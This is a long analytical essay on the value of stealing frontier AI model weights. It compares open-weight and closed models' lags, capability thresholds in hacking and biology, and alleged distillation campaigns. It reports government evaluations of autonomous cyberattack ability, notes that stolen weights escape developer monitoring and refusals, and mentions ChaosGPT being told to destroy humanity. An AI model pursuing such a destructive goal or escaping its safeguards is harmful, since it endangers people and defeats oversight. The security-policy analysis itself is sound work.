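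This worry is realistic because followers don't catch up evenly. Epoch AI finds that training on a stronger model's outputs helps much more with some skills than with others, and can produce models that do well on particular tests but less well in general. Developers may also be slow to release the abilities that matter most to a state. OpenAI is rewriting its framework partly because it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's definition of that threshold includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For an intelligence agency that wanted this ability, a free model that was nearly as good on average would be a poor substitute.

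Theft may also be so cheap that a small payoff justifies it. Dean judged in 2025 that leading AI start-ups could reliably stop an attacker with a budget of up to $10,000, but not a criminal group with ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. By his count, state agencies around the world carry out more than 100 operations a year on the scale of the $10 million one described earlier. In the invented example used earlier, having a model one month sooner is worth $200 million to a rival, so a $10 million operation that saves one month is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 5%.

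That calculation leaves out retaliation. A rival that fears sanctions or a counterattack might decide that one month isn't worth the risk, while one that expects to escape detection, or is already under heavy sanctions, might go ahead.

A rival also has to decide whether to steal before it knows how quickly it will catch up on its own. A state can keep its own research going while its spies work, and use the stolen model only if the research is late. If the theft takes three months and the research is equally likely to take one month or five, the theft saves two months in the slower case and none in the faster one. It therefore saves one month on average, even though the research would also take three months on average.

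Fast catch-up most clearly makes theft pointless when the rival is confident that, before it could get a stolen model running, it will have one that is equally good and has the particular ability it wants. A rival that is only close behind may still try to steal the weights if the operation is cheap and it doesn't expect to be punished.

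## The view that the value depends on the intended use, not on the lead

If someone wants to use a stolen model to do serious harm, it matters little that the developer will soon have a better one, because the stolen model will still be good enough for that purpose. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the interviewer asks whether stolen weights lose value because the next generation will soon surpass them, and Nevo replies that it depends on what the thief wants them for. Nevo accepts that the point is relevant if countries are competing to have the best models for economic progress, though theft might still give the thief years of advantage. But Nevo worries most about people who would use a model "to do something terrible".

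Nevo's main example is biology, which Nevo considers one of the most plausible routes to global harm. In August 2024, Nevo thought language models were close to giving useful advice on biological research, but wasn't sure they would make much difference. Some people are also willing to give a model a terrible goal, seriously or not. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, somebody had used it to build a program called ChaosGPT and told it to try to destroy humanity. It didn't get far because AI agents were bad at complex planning.

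When OpenAI builds a better model, a stolen copy of the old one is no less useful to a terrorist. But if a free model is as good as the stolen one, the terrorist didn't need to steal it.

### Thresholds instead of months

Nevo's argument could be adapted to allow for free models. A stolen model would then be worth a lot if it crosses a capability threshold that no freely available model has crossed, but little more than an open-weight model once one crosses the same threshold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to publishing models: an open model that only repeats abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk.

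Two invented cases show how this view differs from measuring value by the time saved. In both, theft takes three months, open-weight models improve as fast as the leader did, and the thief's best alternative is to wait for one. In the first case, the leader is twelve months ahead, but its model and the best open-weight model are both past the threshold for some harmful use. In the second, the leader is four months ahead, but its model has just crossed the threshold and no open-weight model has.

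| | Lead over open-weight models | Time saved | Open-weight model past the threshold? | Value to a rival in the race | Value to someone who wants only the harmful ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 12 months | 9 months | Yes | High | Low |
| Case 2 | 4 months | 1 month | No | Low | High |

The "high" in the last column depends on the thief being in a hurry. A patient thief could wait four months and download a model that does the job, so stealing would bring the attack forward by only a month, as the time-saved account would predict. That month is worth more if defenders are using it to prepare, for example by having the new model find flaws in their software and repairing them before attackers have anything as good.

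The two accounts also agree at the extremes. If an open-weight model will match the stolen model before the thief can run it, the theft is pointless on both accounts. If the leader is several years ahead and has the only model past the threshold, its weights are very valuable on both accounts.

The lead also matters more to the threshold account than Nevo's reply suggests. Suppose the leader crosses one important threshold a year and open-weight models cross it six months later. Then for half of each year, only closed models have a particular dangerous ability. A theft that takes three months has to start in the first three months of that period to be of any use before the open-weight model arrives. If open-weight models were only two months behind, a theft started during that period would always finish too late.

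### Reasons to steal when nobody is ahead

Some uses of stolen weights don't require the stolen model to be better than its rivals. If two companies had equally good closed models, a terrorist group would still gain by stealing either one, because it could then use the model without the developer's monitoring or refusals.

The gap that matters to this kind of thief is the one between closed and open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once people have downloaded its open-weight model. An open-weight model as good as the stolen one would therefore give the thief nearly the same freedom.

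A state might also steal a rival's model to study that particular model. If an army relies on a model to analyse intelligence or defend its networks, an enemy with a copy could test it as often as it liked and learn where it makes mistakes, without the developer noticing. The enemy might not find those mistakes by testing its own model, even if that model were as good or better, so even the leader could have a reason to steal a follower's model.

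Armed forces have long studied each other's equipment in this way. When a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25 fighter in 1976, American specialists took the aircraft apart, even though the United States had good fighters of its own.

What the enemy learns is useful only while the army keeps using that model, or a successor with the same faults. If the army replaced its model every few months, the enemy would have little time to benefit. So the fact that the developer will soon have a better model matters here, unlike in Nevo's case.

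### Thresholds that open-weight models have reached

Open-weight models have caught up with closed ones on some tests of biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one that covers troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on this test, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Anyone who wanted only the ability this test measures would have gained almost nothing by stealing OpenAI's closed model. But answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so the scores don't show that any of these models would enable a novice to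 make a weapon.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than finding that they would. Companies' verdicts also differ. According to *BioTIER* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction. A thief would have trouble knowing whether a particular model was worth stealing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed ones.

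Hacking is easier to test. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

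In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result was gaining the ability to run any code they chose. The most capable models did this with 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did it with none. So in July a criminal who wanted to attack poorly defended small firms already had a free model that could sometimes do it, while an intelligence agency that wanted to break into a modern browser would have gained a great deal by stealing a closed model.

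That advantage may not have lasted long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which another free model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI still puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

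The network test also shows that a threshold can be gradual. The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with Kimi K3's one, so a thief with the best model would succeed about seven times as often as someone using Kimi K3. A criminal who can try again on another company may not mind the lower success rate, because ten independent attempts with a one in ten chance each have about a 65% chance of at least one success. A spy who will get only one attempt before the target notices would much prefer the better model, even though the free one can sometimes complete the attack.

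### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight developers can also choose to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights they publish. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as that training increased. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both from the training of the version whose weights it would publish, but kept the general coding tasks. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

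Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test, in which a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version with them solved 81%. The original Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The extra training had therefore added about 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them. A model that is good at writing and understanding code is probably fairly good at attacking it too.

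The cuts probably made little difference to what a hacker could get for free. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a hacker could download that instead. The cuts would make closed models much more worth stealing only if they went deeper and most other open-weight developers made them too. Open-weight models might then match closed ones in most respects but be a year behind in hacking, and theft would be the main way to get the missing ability without a developer monitoring its use.

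Governments might also push developers in that direction. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. If China adopted the rules and applied them to published weights, foreign hackers would have worse free models and more reason to steal weights.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check a comparison based on an internal test. Closed models on public sale also come with monitoring and refusals, so a free model that is slightly worse at hacking could still be more useful to a criminal. Other open-weight models would have been a fairer baseline, and by Moonshot's own figures K3.1 Pro was behind at least one of those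 too.

### Whether capable thieves care about time

The obvious reply to Nevo is that terrorists can't steal a frontier model. The thieves who can are mostly states, and those with the most reason to try are in the AI race, where time does matter. Banerjee takes roughly this view. He thinks AI is very unlikely to help less capable groups enough for them to attack leading laboratories, and that states would be the worse threat even if it did.

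The reply is probably right about most serious attempts at theft, but it understates the risk from criminals and insiders. Dean judged in 2025 that leading AI start-ups couldn't reliably stop a well-funded criminal group. An employee, who wouldn't need a state's hacking skills, might also leak the weights because of bribery, blackmail or ideology. Nevo illustrates this risk with hypothetical numbers. If a company gives 50 people full access and is 98% confident in each of them, there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one leaks the weights, assuming they decide independently.

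Some states have skilled hackers but no frontier laboratory. Such a state might want a model for spying or sabotage even with no hope of winning the race, and the threshold account fits it well. A state that is in the race also has intelligence agencies that want particular abilities, so it could steal a model mainly to help its researchers catch up and then use the same copy for hacking.

Criminals who could steal the weights mostly want money, and a hijacked account or a free model is usually enough for that. Few people would use a model to kill on a large scale, and most of them are not very capable, so probably only a small number could steal the weights.

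That makes Nevo's argument stronger as a reason to protect the weights than as a prediction of who will steal them. A theft could be worth little to the thief and still do enormous damage to everyone else. A developer worried about mass murder therefore has reason to protect its weights even if a stolen copy would sell for a low price or its nearest competitor is only two months behind.

If a state in the race steals the weights, someone else could also end up misusing them. The state probably wouldn't publish them, since being found out would, according to Banerjee, hurt its diplomatic relations. But it might share them with an ally or guard them badly, and a terrorist group that could never have broken into the original developer might then get the model.

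## How far behind the followers are

In the first half of 2026, American AI executives and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, estimates of its lag behind the best American models ranged from zero to more than seven months.

Most of the estimates below come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01. Axios reported the coding result, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the lag on the Progress Index.

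| Test | How far Kimi K3 was behind |
|---|---|
| Arena's tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites) | Not behind |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months when the weights came out |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | More than 7 months |

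All of these estimates measure the lead as the time since closed models reached Kimi K3's level. They differ mostly because they use different tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its Intelligence Index to agent work and short coding problems, so scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 is good at both kinds of task. In *Open models recap*, the engineer Florian Brand complained to Lambert that each side cites its favourite benchmarks, so the same new model is described as at the frontier or a year behind depending on who is arguing. He admitted that he had done this himself.

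### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score with a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time, so that a good result on a hard test counts for more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses the simplest version:

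chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task, and when they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts capability into a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

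Estimating how far behind the followers are requires converting differences in scores into differences in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed by three months on average since January 2023, or about seven points on its index. Its next measurement, covering January 1 to May 28, 2026, showed a gap of four months, or eight points.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. Epoch AI counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

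The measured lag also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026, just above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) and just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5, or five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Headlines usually give only one of these figures, though both are correct.

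The lag also grows between releases. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the model it had matched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. Among other flagship models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

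These measurements mostly cover open-weight models, but a state deciding whether to steal weights also cares how far behind its own laboratories are. For China, the two gaps have been nearly the same. In Epoch AI's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

### Public tests and private ones

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public questions. It found the largest differences on those two and on a hacking test. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Both models scored 96% on a set of public mathematics problems from a Princeton competition.

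A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The analysts measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same.

The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tailor their training more closely to the public tests. They might train on similar tasks, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies' copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's own. OpenAI has also had access to many of FrontierMath's problems, which may have helped its scores.

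Poor hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test to check that the model was working properly. It did the same for a later model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had placed GLM-5.2 between two Claude models from the previous two months on standard coding tests. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of the six-month-old GPT-5.2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with the 60% that CAISI had recorded for the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

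Private tests matter more to a thief who wants a model for real work, such as research, because no model can have trained on the answers to new problems. For such work, six to ten months is therefore a better estimate of the lead than the usual three or four.

### Hacking

The lag in hacking has been shorter than the private tests of general ability suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 small tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require long planning, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because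 it has fewer of those tests. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking.

In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. If the lag fell from about eight months to about five and a half in a little over a year, the followers advanced roughly 1.2 times as fast as the leaders had.

This narrowing may not have continued. AISI warned that its results didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking ability it saw in April from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the lag didn't necessarily grow between July and October.

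The gap varies by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a test of spatial reasoning.

It is even harder to say whether the overall gap is growing. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it had grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, while Raschka's figures put Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro closer to the frontier than R1 had been. The gap is hard to track over time because good models all score high on old benchmarks, and old models all score low on benchmarks written for today's models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore compares the models of each era on benchmarks that mattered at the time.

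### How long the followers still need

What a thief saves depends on the catch-up time, not the lead. The best public attempt to forecast the catch-up time for a particular model is scaling01's estimate of when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on April 7, 2026, but released it only to selected defenders of computer systems.

Mythos Preview had no score on Epoch AI's index, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5. The forecasts extend one straight trend line through the best Chinese models and others through the models of individual laboratories. The lags scaling01 reports start from Mythos Preview's release in April, so the time remaining as of mid-July is about three months shorter.

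| Trend | Expected to match Mythos Preview | Months after its release | Months left on July 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models together | March 7, 2027 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | 5.3 |

Suppose that in mid-July China was deciding whether to steal Mythos Preview and expected the theft to take three months. Subtracting those three months from the lead based on Kimi K3, 4.4 to 5.3 months, gives a saving of 1.4 to 2.3 months. Subtracting them from the eleven months since release gives eight. The forecast implies a saving of 4.7 months on the national trend and about 2.4 months for the fastest laboratories. The usual figure, based on Kimi K3, is therefore too low, especially on the national trend, and the eleven-month figure is much too high.

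Chinese developers as a group were 5.3 months behind and were forecast to take another 7.7 months to cover that gap, which implies a pace of about 0.7 times the leader's old pace. Moonshot was moving at almost exactly the leader's old pace. These estimates are quite uncertain. Even if Mythos Preview's score is exactly right, the 90% range for the national trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

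The published lead in months depends only on when closed models passed Kimi K3's level. If Mythos Preview had scored 171 instead of 161, Kimi K3 would still have been 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, so they would have needed seven to nine months longer to match Mythos Preview, and its weights would have been far more valuable to steal.

### What later models did

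Raschka's figures allow a fairly clean check of how quickly followers catch up. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when Moonshot published its weights in late July. About 100 days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The first closed model to score that highly was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model publicly available in July. Moonshot therefore closed a 95-day gap in about 100 days or less, a catch-up speed of roughly one.

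This also suggests that the national forecast for matching Mythos Preview was too slow. Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index seven months after Mythos Preview's release. But Chinese models look better on the Progress Index than on Epoch AI's, and in mid-July Kimi K3's lag was about two months shorter on it. Adding two months to correct for this puts the match around the turn of the year, close to scaling01's forecast for Moonshot and well before March.

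The choice of index affects other results too. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index on the day it was announced, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1 scored 53, so on this index Moonshot had already overtaken a model that it had only just matched on the Progress Index.

In hacking, an open-weight model may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do five months earlier. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start on similarly capable models, and Fasano and colleagues say that those models have now arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes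 with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, counted back from mid-September, when GLM-5.3 was already out, would put it level with the frontier of February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could probably build complete attacks too, but less well than Mythos Preview.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic gained those 13 points in about seven months. At the rates scaling01 measured in July, Moonshot or Z.ai would need ten to eleven months, which again gives a catch-up speed of 0.6 to 0.7.

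There are two reasonable ways to forecast the followers' progress. If they keep repeating what the leader did a few months earlier, they will stay about the same number of months behind, and their catch-up time will equal the lead. Epoch AI's averages of three and four months over more than three years support this, as does the progress from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. If they instead keep gaining the same number of points each year while the leader speeds up, they will fall further behind. The evidence so far favours the first forecast for released models on public tests, but it is weaker for private tests, where the measured gap has grown.

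### Models that the leader keeps back

Almost every figure above leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public test results, and says this may make its estimate too low. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Mythos Preview illustrates how long the delay between internal use and public release can be. Some version of it was available to Anthropic's employees on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The public didn't get a model about as good, Fable 5, until June 9. Dating that level of ability from the public release would therefore place it three and a half months too late.

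If leaders routinely wait six weeks before releasing a model and followers release theirs at once, the real lead is six weeks longer than the measured one. Any delay by followers reduces that difference. Lambert says Chinese developers used to publish weights within days, or perhaps a week, of finishing training. Because Kimi K3 is so large, he thought people might need an extra month before they could retrain it and use it at scale. Brand was less worried, because hosting companies now often get the weights early and prepare for the release.

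That extra month delays a company waiting to download the model, but not Moonshot, which already had a working copy. If the Chinese government could get the model directly from Moonshot, it would catch up as soon as Moonshot finished training, so it would have less reason to steal frontier weights than the public dates imply.

Leaders may also hold back their best models, which makes followers seem to be catching up even if the real gap hasn't changed. In July, scaling01 suspected that this explained much of Kimi K3's apparent success. Anthropic and OpenAI faced legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities, and had presumably already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks later, so it is plausible that this model was already trained in July. According to scaling01, American developers also test their models for safety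 much more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, which could add another month to the gap.

A public ranking therefore gives only a minimum for the lead of the best model a thief could steal. To allow roughly for this, the table adds the delay seen with Mythos Preview, between six weeks and three and a half months, to the lead on general ability. The true lead could be higher if a developer had an unreleased model much better than its last release.

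The table gives plausible values for late 2026, in months and rounded. One catch-up-time column assumes the follower moves at the leader's old pace, and the other assumes 0.7 times that pace, as in scaling01's national forecast. Followers could catch up slightly faster in hacking than either column shows if the narrowing that AISI saw has resumed.

| What the follower is trying to match | Lead | Catch-up time at the leader's old pace | Catch-up time at 0.7 times that pace |
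|---|---|---|---|
| Released models on the Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Released models on Epoch AI's index (Epoch AI, scaling01) | 4–6 | 4–6 | 6–9 |
| Released models in hacking (AISI, CAISI, Barry) | 4–7 | 4–7 | 6–10 |
| Released models on tests that include private questions (CAISI and the 17-benchmark analysis) | 6–10 | 6–10 | 9–14 |
| Unreleased models, general ability (Epoch AI's range plus the Mythos Preview delay) | 5.5–9.5 | 5.5–9.5 | 8–14 |

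## How much distillation gives a follower without theft

Followers catch up faster partly by using the leaders' own products. A company that can't get the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, can still ask Claude millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. If this gives a follower most of what the weights would, stealing the weights adds little.

### Learning from another model's answers

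A developer that distils a stronger model, the teacher, sends it many prompts and saves the replies. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those replies word by word, just as the student earlier learned to predict text from the internet. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In the original method, published in 2015, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word.

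Suppose the teacher gives "hot" a 70% chance of being the next word, "warm" 25%, and everything else 5%. The original method uses all of these numbers at once, by minimising

loss = −Σ T(w) log S(w)

where T(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and S(w) is the student's. A customer usually sees only the word that the teacher picked, w*, so the student has to minimise

loss = −log S(w*)

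Averaged over enough replies, training on a model's replies is equivalent to training on its probabilities. But a customer needs many replies to learn what a single set of probabilities would show, and according to Lambert, companies' APIs don't reveal the information that the original distillation method needs.

They also tend to hide the model's reasoning, the long working-out before an answer. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that replies without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, partly to make the text less useful to anyone training another model.

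Distillation passes on the abilities that the prompts call for, so a developer that asks mostly about programming will mainly get a model that is better at programming. It works less well for general knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from its larger ones, often do worse on questions that require recalling facts. Anthropic warns that the original model's safeguards are unlikely to carry over, though a rival may not care about losing them.

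A thief with a copy of the weights gets the whole model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about.

| | Distillation | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower gets | Its own model, which imitates some of the teacher's abilities | The teacher itself |
| What it can see | Replies, often with the reasoning hidden or shortened | All the reasoning and every probability |
| How much it can use the teacher | As much as it can pay for, until the developer cuts it off | As much as its own chips allow |
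| What it can modify | The student | The teacher, including its safeguards |
| Training still needed | A good deal | None, unless it wants to change the model |
| Does it work on models kept inside the company? | No | Yes |

A stolen model would also be an ideal teacher, because the thief could use the original 2015 method and the developer couldn't cut off access. So a lab that is already good at distillation might get more out of stolen weights than one that has never tried it.

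### What Anthropic and the US government have reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. Most prompts were about coding, using software tools, and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

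In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that, according to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the numbers again.

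| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |

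The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's increase is the most striking, from 150,000 exchanges in the whole campaign disclosed in February to more than five times that many every day in July.

In February, Lambert estimated that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, because the team behind Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost about $2 million. Even at ten times that price, the data would cost much less than a frontier training run.

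The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much training data the companies got. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But Anthropic can count only the traffic to Claude that it detected. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees systematically harvested its models' outputs.

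These are all accusations by companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic also uses them to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. It says it matched some of the accounts to named researchers or senior staff. That is fairly specific evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They describe distillation as the core of the AI strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "not merely a supplement". They say the six companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and have shortened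 their development times and cut their costs significantly as a result.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The campaigns show that the companies want the data badly, but not how much of their models' ability comes from it.

Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, so these two models can't explain its success. They might have helped with later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but the agencies should have made that clear.

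The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that the company must have set a world record, since by his count Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had first released Fable on June 9, so Moonshot may have had up to five weeks. That is enough time to add some examples from Fable late in training, but hardly enough to build a model around them.

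The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is much better than the evidence that it distilled Fable 5 into K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic says that the vast majority of the customer requests it examined went to its Opus models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also saw no evidence for the accusation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

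### How the companies and China responded

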